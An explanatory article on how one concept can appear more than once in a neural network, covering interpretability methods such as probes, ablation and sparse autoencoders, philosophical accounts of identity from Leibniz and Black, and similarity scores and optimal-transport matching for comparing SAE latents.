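# Duplicated and Split Features in Neural Networks

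## Features, latents and the ways one concept can appear twice

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on examples. Nobody writes concepts into the network by hand, and ordinary training does not require exactly one representation of each concept. A trained network may have one representation of a concept such as "is a city", or several, such as one for English text and another for photographs, or a main copy and a spare.

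The tools researchers use to study networks are a second source of duplicates. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, relies heavily on methods that break a network's internal state into pieces and label each one. Such a method can return three pieces for "is a city" when the network has only one representation of it. Anyone who wants to delete a concept from a network, or monitor for it, needs to know whether the duplicates are in the network or only in the method's output. If the network holds two working copies, deleting one may change very little, but if the method has split one representation into three pieces, deleting one piece may remove only a third of the concept.

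Some duplicates can be merged into a single representation that serves every use of both. When merging would lose something, the two can instead be linked, that is, kept separate but connected so that information can pass between them.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. One common function, the ReLU, outputs the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons that compute in parallel make up a layer, and each layer passes its outputs to the next.

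A layer's activation for one input is the list of numbers, or vector, that its neurons output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), assigns each token a vector, and refines that vector through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads and moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron is an ordinary set of neurons applied to each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. An "activation" in a transformer therefore usually means the vector at one layer and one token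 position.

Early interpretability work looked for meaning one neuron at a time, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a two-neuron example to show that this can result from the choice of coordinate system. Suppose one property lies along the first neuron's axis and a second property along the other's. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The rotation preserves how the directions are arranged relative to each other, and a direction can point anywhere in the space, along one neuron's axis or between several.

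The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. A feature, in this usage, is a property that the network represents, and it exists in the network whether or not any tool has found it. In symbols:

a(x) ≈ f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ

Here a(x) is the activation on input x, each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is present in x. For a sentence about rain in Paris, f(x) would be large for the features "is a city" and "concerns weather" and zero for "is computer code". If the hypothesis holds for a feature, adding more of its direction to the activation should push the network's output towards the concept.

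Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions and so can't be a single direction. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, add that simply summing feature vectors loses order, since "contains 2", "contains 1" and "contains 7" add up to the same vector for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. Most research on duplicates still works on the assumption that features are directions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states a version of the hypothesis in terms of an "approximately non-redundant" set of directions, which largely rules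 out, by assumption, two directions that do the same job.

A space with m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more than m features by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. The interference is usually tolerable if only a few features are present at once.

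Cosine similarity measures the overlap. For two vectors u and v it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect it, so a weak and a strong instance of the same direction still score 1.

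### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, using labelled examples, to predict some property of the input. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant, and turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that later layers may never use it.

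Ablation tests whether a network uses a component by removing the component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. The experimenter sets the component's activation either to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zero is a rather arbitrary choice because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the component.

Activation patching is more selective than plain ablation. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one internal activation, and copies it into the same place during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this method because the two prompts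 differ only in the landmark, so patching leaves alone the parts of the model that handle English or recognise a statement about a place.

Duplicates make a negative result hard to interpret. If removing one representation of some information doesn't change the output, the network may not use that information, or it may use a second representation of it. Barez and colleagues give this warning about experiments that erase a probe's direction from the activations.

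### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a concept that somebody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from one location in the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation a(x) into a list of nonnegative numbers h(x), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

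â(x) = Dh(x) + b = h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ + b

The columns d₁ to dₘ of the matrix D are the decoder directions, and b is a constant vector. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) call each pair of an activation hⱼ and a direction dⱼ a latent. The full set of latents is the dictionary. It usually has several times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, to make room for features in superposition.

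Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

loss = ‖a(x) − â(x)‖² + λ · S(h(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, S, is a penalty for using latents, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction error is allowed in exchange for fewer active latents. L0, the number of active latents on an input, measures sparsity directly, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, and training works by following slopes. The standard SAE therefore penalises L1, the sum of the latents' activations. The top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder direction at one, because training could otherwise lower L1 without any gain in sparsity by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to match.

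Suppose a network has only two features, "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and its activation is (3, 4). A dictionary with one latent for each feature rebuilds the activation exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7. Adding a latent for "blue square" with direction (0.6, 0.8) lets the dictionary rebuild the same activation from that latent alone, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5. This lowers the loss, so training favours the combined latent even though the network has no separate feature for "blue square".

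*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination, so "blue" is part of three latents.

"Latent" and "feature" need to be separate terms. A latent is something an SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature of the network. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, so readers can easily mistake a statement about a dictionary for a statement about a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. A single latent may then cover both.

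### How one concept comes to appear twice

In the strict sense, a duplicate is a second representation that has the same function as the first on every input considered. Redundancy is a looser term for having more representations or components than the behaviour requires.

Identical neurons are the simplest duplicates. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and the same bias give the same output on every input. If the next layer multiplies one output by 2 and the other by 3, a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 5 would have the same effect.

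A backup component matters only when another component fails. For example, a language model should supply "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. One attention head normally copies the name to the output. If that head is disabled, a second head that had been contributing little takes over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. The two heads are redundant but not strict duplicates, because they behave differently when both are working.

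Feature splitting happens in the dictionary, when several latents in a larger SAE replace one in a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that splits into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In a related effect, feature absorption, a general latent is inactive where a more specific one has taken over its contribution. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), for example, the latent for words beginning with S is inactive on the word "short".

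One concept may also lie along different directions for different inputs. The word "dog" might move an activation in one direction and a photograph of a dog in another, with a cosine similarity near zero between the two. The network could be representing one concept twice, or it could have two concepts, "written dog" and "pictured dog". Which description fits depends a good deal on whether later layers treat the two directions alike. Finding one direction for a concept does not rule out others. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

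Finally, a network could store one fact in two places. Suppose an early layer adds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and a later layer adds it again from its own weights. Both layers may write along the same direction, so the duplication is in the weights. Someone who changes Paris to Rome in the early layer may find that the model still answers Paris.

### Duplicates in the network and duplicates in the dictionary

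Identical neurons, backup heads and facts stored twice are properties of the network, and exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Split latents, however, depend on the SAE. Training a larger SAE on the same activations can split one base64 latent into three without changing the network's weights.

This kind of duplicate can have the same loss as a single latent. Suppose two latents with the same direction d replace one latent with direction d and activation z(x). The first is active, with value z(x), on half of the inputs where the original was active, and the second is active with that value on the other half. If the encoder can tell the two halves apart, the reconstruction, L0 and L1 are unchanged on every input. Suvorikova and colleagues use this arrangement as their idealised model of a split, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that the standard objective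 does not directly penalise redundancy among decoder directions.

Conversely, a network sometimes contains a duplicate that the dictionary does not show. When two identical neurons write in the same direction, their outputs sum in the residual stream, and an SAE trained there may learn one latent for the pair. Similarly, an SAE trained at a single layer does not directly show how many earlier layers stored the fact.

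Counting latents therefore cannot establish how many times a network represents something. Two latents for "dog" might correspond to two representations in the network, or to two parts of one. Training a second SAE with a different width or random initialization gives some evidence, because a duplicate that appears only under some settings probably comes from the SAE rather than the network. A duplicate that persists is harder to judge, since the same loss encourages splitting in every SAE trained with it.

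## Identity, exact similarity and sameness of kind

The word "same" has more than one meaning. "The same feature, twice" can sound like a contradiction because, in one of those meanings, if two things are the same then there is only one of them.

Numerical identity is the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. Qualitative identity is the sharing of properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* treats it as a matter of degree. A poodle and a Great Dane have some qualitative identity because both are dogs, and two poodles have more. Exact similarity is the highest degree, where two things share every property under consideration.

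Suppose two teams study the same network and each reports a neuron for Paris. If both teams found neuron 407, they reported one neuron twice, and the network does not contain a duplicate. If one team found neuron 407 and the other found neuron 812, and the two neurons have equal weights, the network does contain a duplicate, because these are two neurons that are exactly alike.

Numerical identity is reflexive (everything is identical to itself), symmetric (if a is identical to b, then b is identical to a) and transitive (if a is identical to b and b to c, then a is identical to c). Any relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation, and it sorts things into classes that don't overlap. Having the same shape is also an equivalence relation.

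### Types and tokens

Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if one counts word types ("remember" and "homework"), and four if one counts word tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. The philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced these terms in 1906, observing that a printed page has about twenty "the"s, although English has only one word "the".

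Two neurons with equal weights are two tokens of one type, like two inscriptions of the word "homework". The phrase "the same feature, twice" then makes sense, because it means the network has two representations of one property.

The distinction between types and tokens doesn't determine which types to use. Two neurons that differ only in their outgoing weights are one type if we classify neurons by what they respond to, and two types if we classify them by all their weights. We can also count different kinds of token. A neuron that activates at forty occurrences of "dog" produces forty events but is still one neuron. Questions about duplicates normally concern neurons (or directions, or heads) rather than events.

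### Leibniz's two principles

Two principles associated with the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz connect identity with the sharing of properties. The indiscernibility of identicals runs from identity to shared properties:

If x = y, then for every property F, x has F if and only if y has F.

Hardly anyone disputes this. In practice, people use it to show that things are distinct. If neuron 407 is active on some sentence and neuron 812 is not, they are different neurons.

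The identity of indiscernibles runs the other way:

If, for every property F, x has F if and only if y has F, then x = y.

If no two things can share all their properties, a complete failure to find any difference would prove that there is only one thing. Whether this principle is true depends on what counts as a property. One property of neuron 407 is being identical with neuron 407, which is true of no other neuron. If such properties count, the principle is true but trivial, because it means only that different things are different.

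The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* sets out three non-trivial versions of the principle. The weakest excludes only the properties that would make it trivial. A stronger version considers only pure properties, which don't involve any particular object, so it counts being next to a tower but not being next to the Eiffel Tower. The strongest considers only pure properties that are also intrinsic, which roughly means that a thing has them regardless of its relations to anything outside it. On this version, no two drops of water could be exactly alike in themselves.

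Leibniz accepted that consequence. If two drops or leaves looked the same, he could answer that a closer look might reveal a difference, perhaps of a single atom. That answer does not work for the weights of a neural network, which are numbers of finite precision that a program can copy exactly. If neurons count as objects and have no intrinsic properties besides their weights and biases, the strongest version of the principle fails for them.

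Two things may match completely only because the vocabulary used to describe them is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity gives the example of a theory that cannot distinguish people with the same income. Within that theory, "has the same income as" behaves exactly like "is identical to", and it takes a richer theory to tell the people apart. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested reading the poorer theory as a theory of income groups, in which case its count is correct. Similarly, if researchers describe neurons only by their activations on a thousand sentences, two neurons that match on all of them count as one, though another sentence may distinguish them. This is why the definition of a duplicate refers to "every input considered".

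### Black's two spheres

The best-known objection to the identity of indiscernibles comes from Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, a dialogue between A, who defends the principle, and B, who rejects it. B's argument has three premises:

1. A universe could contain nothing but two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter and with the same temperature, colour and so on.
2. In that universe, every quality and every relational characteristic of one sphere also belongs to the other.
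3. The spheres are nevertheless two.

It follows that two things could have all their properties in common. The principle is supposed to be necessarily true, so one possible exception is enough to refute it, even though no such universe exists.

A's replies mostly attack the second premise. A suggests that the spheres can be told apart because each is at some distance from the other and at no distance from itself. B answers that the spheres share these properties, since each is, say, two miles from the centre of a sphere one mile in diameter, and each is in the same place as itself. A then points out that the spheres occupy different places. B replies that in this universe the only reason to call the places different is that different spheres occupy them, so the places can't be what makes the spheres different.

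A also argues that if a traveller arrived and named the spheres Castor and Pollux, being two miles from Castor would surely be a different property from being two miles from Pollux. B agrees that the traveller could name them, but replies that the arrival would be a real change because it would give the spheres new relations (one would be on the traveller's left, for example). Before the traveller arrives, nothing makes either sphere the one called Castor.

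A more recent reply relies on weak discernibility. Two things are weakly discernible if some relation holds between them that at least one of them does not bear to itself. The spheres pass this test because they are two miles from each other and neither is two miles from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the spheres are weakly discernible but denies that this saves the version of the principle restricted to pure properties. Both spheres have the pure property of being two miles from a sphere, so the relation shows that there are two of them without giving either a property the other lacks. I find this answer convincing for that version.

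One form of the bundle theory provides an objection to the third premise. On this view, an object consists entirely of its properties, and those properties are universals, which can be wholly present in several places at once. If the same bundle is present in two places, Black's universe contains a single sphere, two miles away from itself.

*Back to Black* (Calosi and Varzi, 2016) continues the dialogue to test this reply. B asks about a world with one water molecule and a world with an ocean of indiscernible molecules, and A has to accept that both contain one molecule. To distinguish the two worlds, A can say that in the ocean world a molecule is at a distance from a molecule. But that sentence is just as true if there are many molecules, and A had earlier refused to treat such facts as a verifiable difference between a world with duplicates and a world without them. Applying the same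 standard throughout, A ends up saying that a world with one sphere in two places is the same world as one with a single sphere in one place. The appeal to double location then adds nothing to A's original denial that two indiscernible things are possible.

A can still object, as Black's original A does, that B simply assumed there were two spheres. B answers that the description illustrates a possibility, and that it is up to A to find a contradiction in it. A can also doubt that being able to imagine something shows that it is possible.

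### Two neurons that differ only in index

Two neurons in one layer, with indices 407 and 812, might each have incoming weights (1, 2), a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 3. On the input (1, 1), each would compute 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and add 3 × 3 = 9 to the next layer's total, so together they would add 18.

A neuron's index is only a label as far as the computation is concerned. Swapping all the weights of any two neurons in a layer leaves the output unchanged, because the next layer adds up their contributions and the order of addition doesn't matter. If the two neurons have equal weights, the swap doesn't even change the table of weights, so their indices distinguish them only as names would.

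In the stored file, however, the index is a real difference, because it identifies where each neuron's weights are. An engineer can set the weights at 407 to zero and leave those at 812 unchanged. Like the traveller's arrival, this is a change, and it produces a new network in which the neurons differ. In the original network, removing either neuron has exactly the same effect, a drop from 18 to 9.

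Neurons that match exactly are still separate neurons, even though only their position distinguishes them. The philosopher Robert Adams gives an argument that supports this. Two spheres that differ in temperature by one degree are clearly two, and it seems odd that removing the difference should leave only one. Critics of Adams question whether anything supports that step for spheres. With neurons, anyone can change a weight from 2.01 to 2.00 so that one neuron exactly matches another, and the layer still has the same number of neurons.

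The layer's output is less informative about the number of neurons, because a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 6 would have the same effect as the pair on every input. In Black's dialogue, B argues that people can verify that there are two of something without telling them apart, as when two magnetic poles produce a characteristic field. The neurons' combined effect doesn't show that there are two of them, so one has to inspect the weights to find out.

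### Vehicle, content and role

Neurons are fairly easy to count, but representations are harder because there are at least three ways to decide whether two of them are the same.

The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a neuron or a pattern of activity. The representation's content is what it is about. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) illustrates the difference with the string "barn", a single vehicle that means a farm building in English and "child" in Swedish. Shea suggests that one pattern of firing in a brain could similarly represent a location during one task and an episode from the animal's past during another.

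A representation's role is what causes it and what it causes. Shea's "syntactic types" are close to roles. They group vehicles that the system processes in the same way, which guarantees that vehicles of the same type have the same content. "Barn" in English and "barn" in Swedish belong to different syntactic types because readers of the two languages process them differently.

The choice between vehicle, content and role changes the count:

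| Case | By vehicle | By content | By role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons with equal weights, both for "dog" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One direction for the word "dog" and another for photographs of dogs, which later layers use differently | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A main attention head and a backup head that supply the same name | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One pattern that represents a place in one task and a past event in another | 1 | 2 | 2 |

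Counting by content requires deciding how finely to divide contents. The second row has a 1 in the content column only if both directions are about dogs, rather than one being about written dogs and the other about pictured dogs. Counting is also harder when two representations are of the same object but this isn't evident from the representations themselves, as with two names for one planet.

Counting by role can divide things too finely. Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013) describes this problem for theories on which a concept's content depends on its inferential connections. If all the connections matter, concept C depends on concept D, D depends on others, and the identity of C ends up depending on the entire network. Any small change in the network would then produce a new concept. One remedy is to count only the connections that matter, but Shea reports that philosophers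 have found these hard to identify for most concepts.

Shea gives an example in which even the number of vehicles depends on the task. A machine takes two screens of blobs. It divides each blob on the first screen into as many parts as there are blobs on the second, and each blob on the second into as many parts as there are blobs on the first. It then merges the pieces in pairs, one from each screen. Say the first screen has 2 blobs with a total area of 6, and the second has 3 blobs with a total area of 9. Each screen yields 6 pieces, so the output is 6 blobs with a total area of 15. The machine has multiplied the numbers of blobs, 2 and 3, and added the total areas, 6 and 9.

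If a printer uses the machine to estimate how much ink two patterns need, it is an adder. Every difference in total area then matters, but the boundaries between blobs don't. If a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply, only the number of blobs matters, so many different areas count as the same vehicle. Shea still regards vehicles as real because both ways of dividing up the machine's states pick out real internal properties, though the task determines which of those properties are vehicles.

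Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, finds a related difficulty in neuroscience. Researchers need a measure of similarity to say that the same pattern has occurred again, in another brain or on another day. It is unclear whether that measure should compare which neurons are active, how they connect or when they fire. In practice, neuroscientists discard detail, for instance by averaging or smoothing, until the patterns match. Mace thinks this is good science, but that it doesn't show that the patterns are real vehicles.

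Artificial networks remove part of this difficulty because researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, but researchers still have to decide which differences to ignore. Mace cites conditions that Shea proposed in 2007 for classifying vehicles in artificial networks: the classification should capture how the network performs its task, and different networks trained on that task should be able to share it. Neither an index nor an exact table of weights meets the second condition, since separately trained networks will rarely have the same weights.

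### Similarity above a threshold

When exact equality is too strict, a natural substitute is to count two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is high enough. Two directions can meet this standard without being identical, and the rule doesn't always sort directions into classes.

Take three directions of length one in a plane, at 0, 25 and 50 degrees:

u = (1, 0), v = (0.906, 0.423), w = (0.643, 0.766)

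The vectors u and v have a cosine similarity of cos 25° ≈ 0.91, as do v and w, while u and w have a cosine similarity of cos 50° ≈ 0.64. With a threshold of 0.9, u counts as the same as v, and v as the same as w, but u does not count as the same as w. The rule is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, so it is not an equivalence relation.

The number of features can depend on which direction a program groups first. If it starts with u and adds every direction whose similarity to u is above the threshold, it gets {u, v} and {w}. Starting with w gives {v, w} and {u}, and starting with v gives a single group of three. Joining all directions connected by a chain of similar pairs gives the same answer regardless of order, but it can group directions that are not similar to each other. Five directions at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 degrees form one group under this rule, although the first and last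 have a cosine similarity of −0.17.

A stricter threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. At a threshold of 0.99, the same failure occurs with directions at 0, 5 and 10 degrees, where each neighbouring pair has a cosine similarity of 0.996 but the outer pair has 0.985. This construction works for any threshold between 0 and 1, with a suitable angle between neighbours. However, if two directions each have a cosine similarity of at least t with a third, where t is positive, their similarity to each other is at least 2t² − 1. This lower bound is 0.62 for a threshold of 0.9 and about 0.96 for 0.99.

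A threshold can still sort a particular set of directions into non-overlapping classes if the directions form tight groups that are far apart, because every pair within a group then passes and every pair across groups fails. Not every set is arranged this way, so someone has to check before using the threshold to count features.

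## Three tests of whether two latents are the same feature

A threshold on cosine similarity compares only the directions of two latents. Latents that point the same way can still be active on different text, and removing them can change the network's output in different ways. Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity score for each of direction, activation, and effect of removal, and work out how far one score limits another. The scores apply to two latents in one SAE, or in two SAEs trained at the same location in the same network.

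### Direction, activation and effect

Decoder similarity is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. The directions have length one, so it is just their dot product:

s_dec(j, k) = dⱼ · dₖ

This score depends only on the SAE's weights, so nobody has to run any text through the network to compute it.

Activation similarity measures how far two latents are active on the same inputs and in the same proportions. It is the mean product of their activations, divided by a factor that removes the effect of scale:

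s_act(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²])

E is the mean over all inputs. Suppose one latent has activations 3, 4, 0, 0 on four tokens and another has 3, 0, 4, 0. The mean product is 9/4 and each mean square is 25/4, so the score is 9/25 = 0.36. SAE activations are never negative, so the score ranges from 0, when the latents are never active together, to 1, when their activations are always proportional.

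Unlike an ordinary correlation, this formula doesn't subtract the mean from each activation, which raises the scores of latents that are active nearly all the time. If two latents independently take the values 2 and 3 with equal probability, their correlation is 0 but their activation similarity is 6.25/6.5, or about 0.96.

Causal similarity compares what happens when each latent is missing. Let F be the rest of the network, from the activation a(x) to some output of interest, such as the scores (logits) that a language model gives to every possible next token. Removing latent j changes the output by

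eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x))

and the similarity of two latents is the normalised mean dot product of these changes:

s_caus(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² · E‖eₖ‖²)

It is 1 if the two removals always change the output in the same way, up to a constant factor, and −1 if they always change it in opposite ways.

All three scores are cosine similarities. Decoder similarity compares the two latents' decoder directions, activation similarity compares their lists of activations across inputs, and causal similarity compares their lists of output changes.

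### Same direction, different inputs

Two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions that both rebuild the network's activation exactly.

In one construction, the network's activation always lies along a single direction g, with a strength z that varies across inputs. One latent is active when z is at most 2, and the other when z is above 2. Both latents have the direction g, so their decoder similarity is 1. But they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

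In the other construction, the activation always has equal strength z along two perpendicular directions. Each direction has its own latent, and both latents have activation z on every input. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

An SAE is more likely to learn two latents that share a direction and take turns being active than two that are always active together in the same proportion. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that a single latent along the combined direction of the second pair gives the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore tends to remove such pairs. Two latents that share a direction and take turns incur no more sparsity penalty than a single latent would.

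The two scores also differ widely on real SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs, which differed only in their random starting weights, on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model that writes simple stories. On average, only about 1% of the latents in one SAE had a partner in another with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. With activation similarity and the same threshold, the figure was 29% to 31%, depending on the topic of the stories. These SAEs keep 16 of their 64 latents active on every token, so activations overlap a good deal by chance. That makes 0.7 easier to reach with activation similarity, so the higher figure doesn't mean that 30% of the latents are really shared. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports both kinds of agreement because directions and activations can behave differently.

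### How the rest of the network changes the comparison

Causal similarity depends on the other two scores and on how later layers use each direction. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Removing latent j subtracts hⱼdⱼ from the activation, so if hⱼdⱼ is small, the output changes by about −hⱼJdⱼ.

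If J is the same on every input, it comes out of the averages, and this linearised causal similarity splits into two factors:

s_lin(j, k) = s_act(j, k) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The second factor is the cosine similarity of the two directions after the rest of the network has transformed them. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

|s_lin(j, k)| ≤ s_act(j, k)

Two latents that are rarely active together therefore can't have a high linearised causal similarity, even if they share a direction.

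The transformation J can change angles a great deal. If two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, then moving along either direction has the same effect on the output. The second factor is therefore 1, even though the directions are at right angles. Directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if later layers respond only to the second coordinate, the second factor is −1. Removing one latent then raises the output, and removing the other lowers it. High decoder similarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two latents to have similar effects.

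In a real network, J varies with the input. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a similar bound still holds, but it gives more weight to inputs on which the output is more sensitive to the two latents. The linear approximation can also fail. For example, if the output is F(z) = z + 10z³ and the activation is z = 0, the slope is 1, so the approximate change from removing a contribution of 1 is −1, while the actual change is −11.

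If two latents are never active on the same input, their causal similarity is exactly zero, with no approximation needed. Removing an inactive latent doesn't change the output, so every product in the average is zero.

### Scores for a split latent

That last point matters for feature splitting. Suppose a latent with activation z splits in the idealised way described earlier, into pieces that share its direction and take turns being active at strength z. The energy of a latent is its mean squared activation. If a piece has a fraction p of the original's energy, its activation similarity to the original is

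s_act = pE[z²] / √(E[z²] · pE[z²]) = √p

A piece with 75% of the energy therefore scores √0.75 ≈ 0.87, and a piece with the other 25% scores √0.25 = 0.50. Energy depends on how strongly a piece activates as well as how often, so a piece that is active on only a quarter of the relevant inputs has 75% of the energy if its activations are three times as strong as the other piece's.

| Pair | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity | Linearised causal similarity, constant J |
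|---|---|---|---|
| Original and 75% piece | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Original and 25% piece | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The two pieces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity, only the larger piece matches the original. If the split had produced ten equal pieces, each would score 0.32 and none would match, although together they would do exactly what the original did. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because a score of 0.5 can also come from an unrelated latent that is active on some of the same inputs.

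### Matching whole dictionaries

Pairwise scores don't determine which latents in one SAE correspond to which in another, because several latents may have the same best match. Li, Yosinski and colleagues met this problem before SAEs existed. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), they trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured the correlation between their units (neurons or image filters) across images. They first matched units one-to-one between networks. This works badly if one network uses six filters for faces and the other uses five, because the sixth filter ends up with a nearly unrelated partner. Even when units could share partners, 17% of first-layer units and 92% of fourth-layer units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. A unit with no one close match could still have several partial ones. In the first layer, Li and colleagues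 could predict a unit fairly well from about five units in the other network, on average.

Optimal transport allows a latent to have several partial counterparts. It is a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another, and it can split what is at one place among several destinations. Suvorikova and colleagues apply it to two SAEs in four steps.

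1. Give each latent a weight equal to its share of the total energy in its SAE. The weights in each SAE add up to 1.
2. Give each pair of latents a cost, 2 × (1 − similarity). With activation similarity, the cost is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for latents that are never active together.
3. Find the transport plan, a table P that shows how much weight goes from each latent in one SAE to each latent in the other. Every latent must send out or receive exactly its own weight, and the plan should make the total cost, the sum of P × cost over all pairs, as low as possible.
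4. Divide each entry of P by the weight of the latent it came from, or of the latent it went to. This gives the fraction of each latent that corresponds to the other.

Suppose SAE A has one latent for cities, with 80% of the energy, and one for weather, with 20%. SAE B has the same weather latent but splits "city" into European cities, with 60% of the energy, and other cities, with 20%. Assume that city latents and weather latents are never active together. The pieces have 75% and 25% of the city latent's energy, so the similarities are the ones in the earlier table, and the cheapest plan is:

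| | European city (0.6) | Other city (0.2) | Weather (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City (0.8) | move 0.6 at cost 0.27 | move 0.2 at cost 1 | move 0 at cost 2 |
| Weather (0.2) | move 0 at cost 2 | move 0 at cost 2 | move 0.2 at cost 0 |

The total cost is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.36, all of it from the city latent. The plan sends 75% of that latent's weight to one piece and 25% to the other, and each piece receives all of its weight from the city latent. This recovers the split, including the small piece that a threshold would miss. If the costs used decoder similarity instead, the total would be zero because the pieces have the same direction as the original, so the choice of similarity determines whether the method finds any difference between the two SAEs here.

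A pair of latents from different SAEs in the TinyStories-1M experiment shows why the direction of the comparison matters. Both have "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On stories about families, the plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second had about 1.8 times as much weight, so it could match nearly all of the first's and still have weight left over. The second is also broader, with words from a list of family terms accounting for 54% of its energy, against 81% for the first. "Mostly contained in" describes this pair better than "same", and a symmetric score such as activation similarity can't express that.

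The comparison also showed that weak latents cause a disproportionate share of the disagreement. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three larger models, and sorted the latents by energy. The weakest latents, which together had about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost. The strongest, with about half the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%. That strong group had at most 16 latents, which were often active on punctuation and function words. Two SAEs can therefore agree well on the few latents that are active almost everywhere and still differ on thousands of rarer ones, which are usually the ones researchers want to interpret.

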